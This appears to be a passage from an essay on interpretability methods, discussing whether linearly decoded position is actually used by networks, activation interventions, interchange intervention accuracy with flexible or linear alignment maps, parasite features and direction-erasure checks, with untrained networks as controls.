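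A variable can also be encoded in a low-variance direction that later layers amplify. Reverse predictivity and spectral concentration will mostly miss it, but a transfer test may detect it. Finally, reverse predictivity depends on what else the network represents. The large DINOv3 decoded positions in the drawn scenes better than the small one, but its reverse predictivity was lower (0.169 versus 0.257). The larger network may use more of its activity for things other than position, which is not a defect in a general-purpose network.

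### Changing the position and observing the output

None of these diagnostics shows that the network uses its information about position. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes among its failure modes the case where researchers treat a concept's linear decodability as evidence that the network computes it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) follows criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), under which an internal state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. Forward decoding tests only the first of these criteria.

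To test for use, a researcher can change the decoded position and let the later layers run. If the probe is W f(x) + b, the smallest change to the activations that moves its prediction by Δ is

Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹Δ

Suppose a network steers an agent through a maze and should turn left at one junction and right at another. The researcher feeds the network the view from the first junction, edits the network's activations so that the decoded position is the second junction, and checks whether the agent turns right. Repeating this for many pairs of junctions gives a success rate.

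On an untrained network, the same formula moves the probe's prediction by exactly Δ, so the changed prediction is not evidence of anything. The network's output matters, but an untrained network has no competent behaviour to change. It turns one way or the other for reasons unrelated to the maze, and although shifting its activations may change the turn, there is no reason to expect the shift to make it correct. Its success rate is still worth measuring because it shows how often the intervention produces the right answer by luck or because one turn is more common.

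An intervention test needs an output that should depend on position. VGG-16 classifies objects, and nobody can say in advance how its labels should change if the camera position it encodes were shifted a metre to the left, so there is no obvious way to score an intervention in the laboratory-room experiment. A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, because a network may encode the same information in several places and use the unchanged copies.

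### Can flexible maps make any network pass?

In causal tests, the alignment map can be too powerful, just as a probe can. This map is an invertible function φ that recodes the activations, and researchers use it to search for a variable because they often don't know which directions hold it. They run the network on two inputs, recode both sets of activations, copy the coordinates assigned to the variable from one set to the other, undo the recoding and let the network finish. They train φ so that the output matches what a proposed algorithm would give after copying the variable's value in the same way. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new examples on which the two outputs match.

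Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map φ can be any invertible function, a suitable φ exists for practically any network and any algorithm that solve the same task. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer keeps all the information in the input and can produce every possible output. The map can then compute the algorithm's variable from the activations and translate its edited value into activations that make the network give the required answer, so the network doesn't have to compute the variable itself.

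The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover untrained networks, but the experiments do. One task was to decide whether two pairs of vectors are of the same kind (both equal or both unequal). With the most flexible map, a small network with random weights reached over 80% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. In another task, a language model had to name the person who receives something in a sentence about two people. Randomly initialised Pythia models reached 100%, although they couldn't do the task at all. The same could presumably happen with position if a flexible map computed an agent's location from an untrained network's record of the agent's moves.

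One reply is to limit the map. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, accuracy on the sentence task stayed low early in training and approached 100% only in the fully trained model, roughly in step with the model's own performance. They say this intuitively favours linear maps, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. The result at least suggests running the same search on untrained copies of the model. If the search also succeeds there, the map is too flexible for its success on the trained model to count as evidence of learning.

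Another reply is that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do with new inputs. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* argues for this, while accepting that, in a minimal sense, a network may implement every algorithm that some map can fit to it. The flexible maps worked on new sentences, but accuracy was low when those sentences used names that were not in the map's training data. This reply seems the better one, because it gives a reason to distrust the flexible maps without assuming that networks store everything linearly.

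Requiring a map to be linear doesn't ensure that it finds a variable the network uses. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained linear maps on a language model so that changing the gender of a sentence's subject switched the verb between singular and plural. No competent model of English uses gender to choose between singular and plural verbs. The map had joined two unrelated directions, one that distinguishes masculine from feminine subjects and another that changes the verb. Similarly, a map trained on a spatial network could join a direction that reveals position, but that the network ignores, to one that controls its turns.

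Removing the directions that a decoder reads is a useful check on whether the model uses them. In a model that adds two-digit numbers, a linear map appeared to find the carried 1. When Sutter and colleagues erased the map's two directions, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it hardly needed them. Erasing random pairs of directions left accuracy at about 99.1%. The small drop doesn't prove that the model didn't use the two directions, since language models can compensate for missing parts.

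Interventions based on an ordinary probe are less prone to this problem because researchers fit the probe to positions, not to the outputs they hope to produce. The probe could still find a steering direction by chance, but such a direction is unlikely to produce the correct next corner on thousands of different streets, as in the tests on the taxi network. The most convincing spatial test would be to fit the directions in one part of a map, intervene in another part and repeat the whole procedure on untrained copies.
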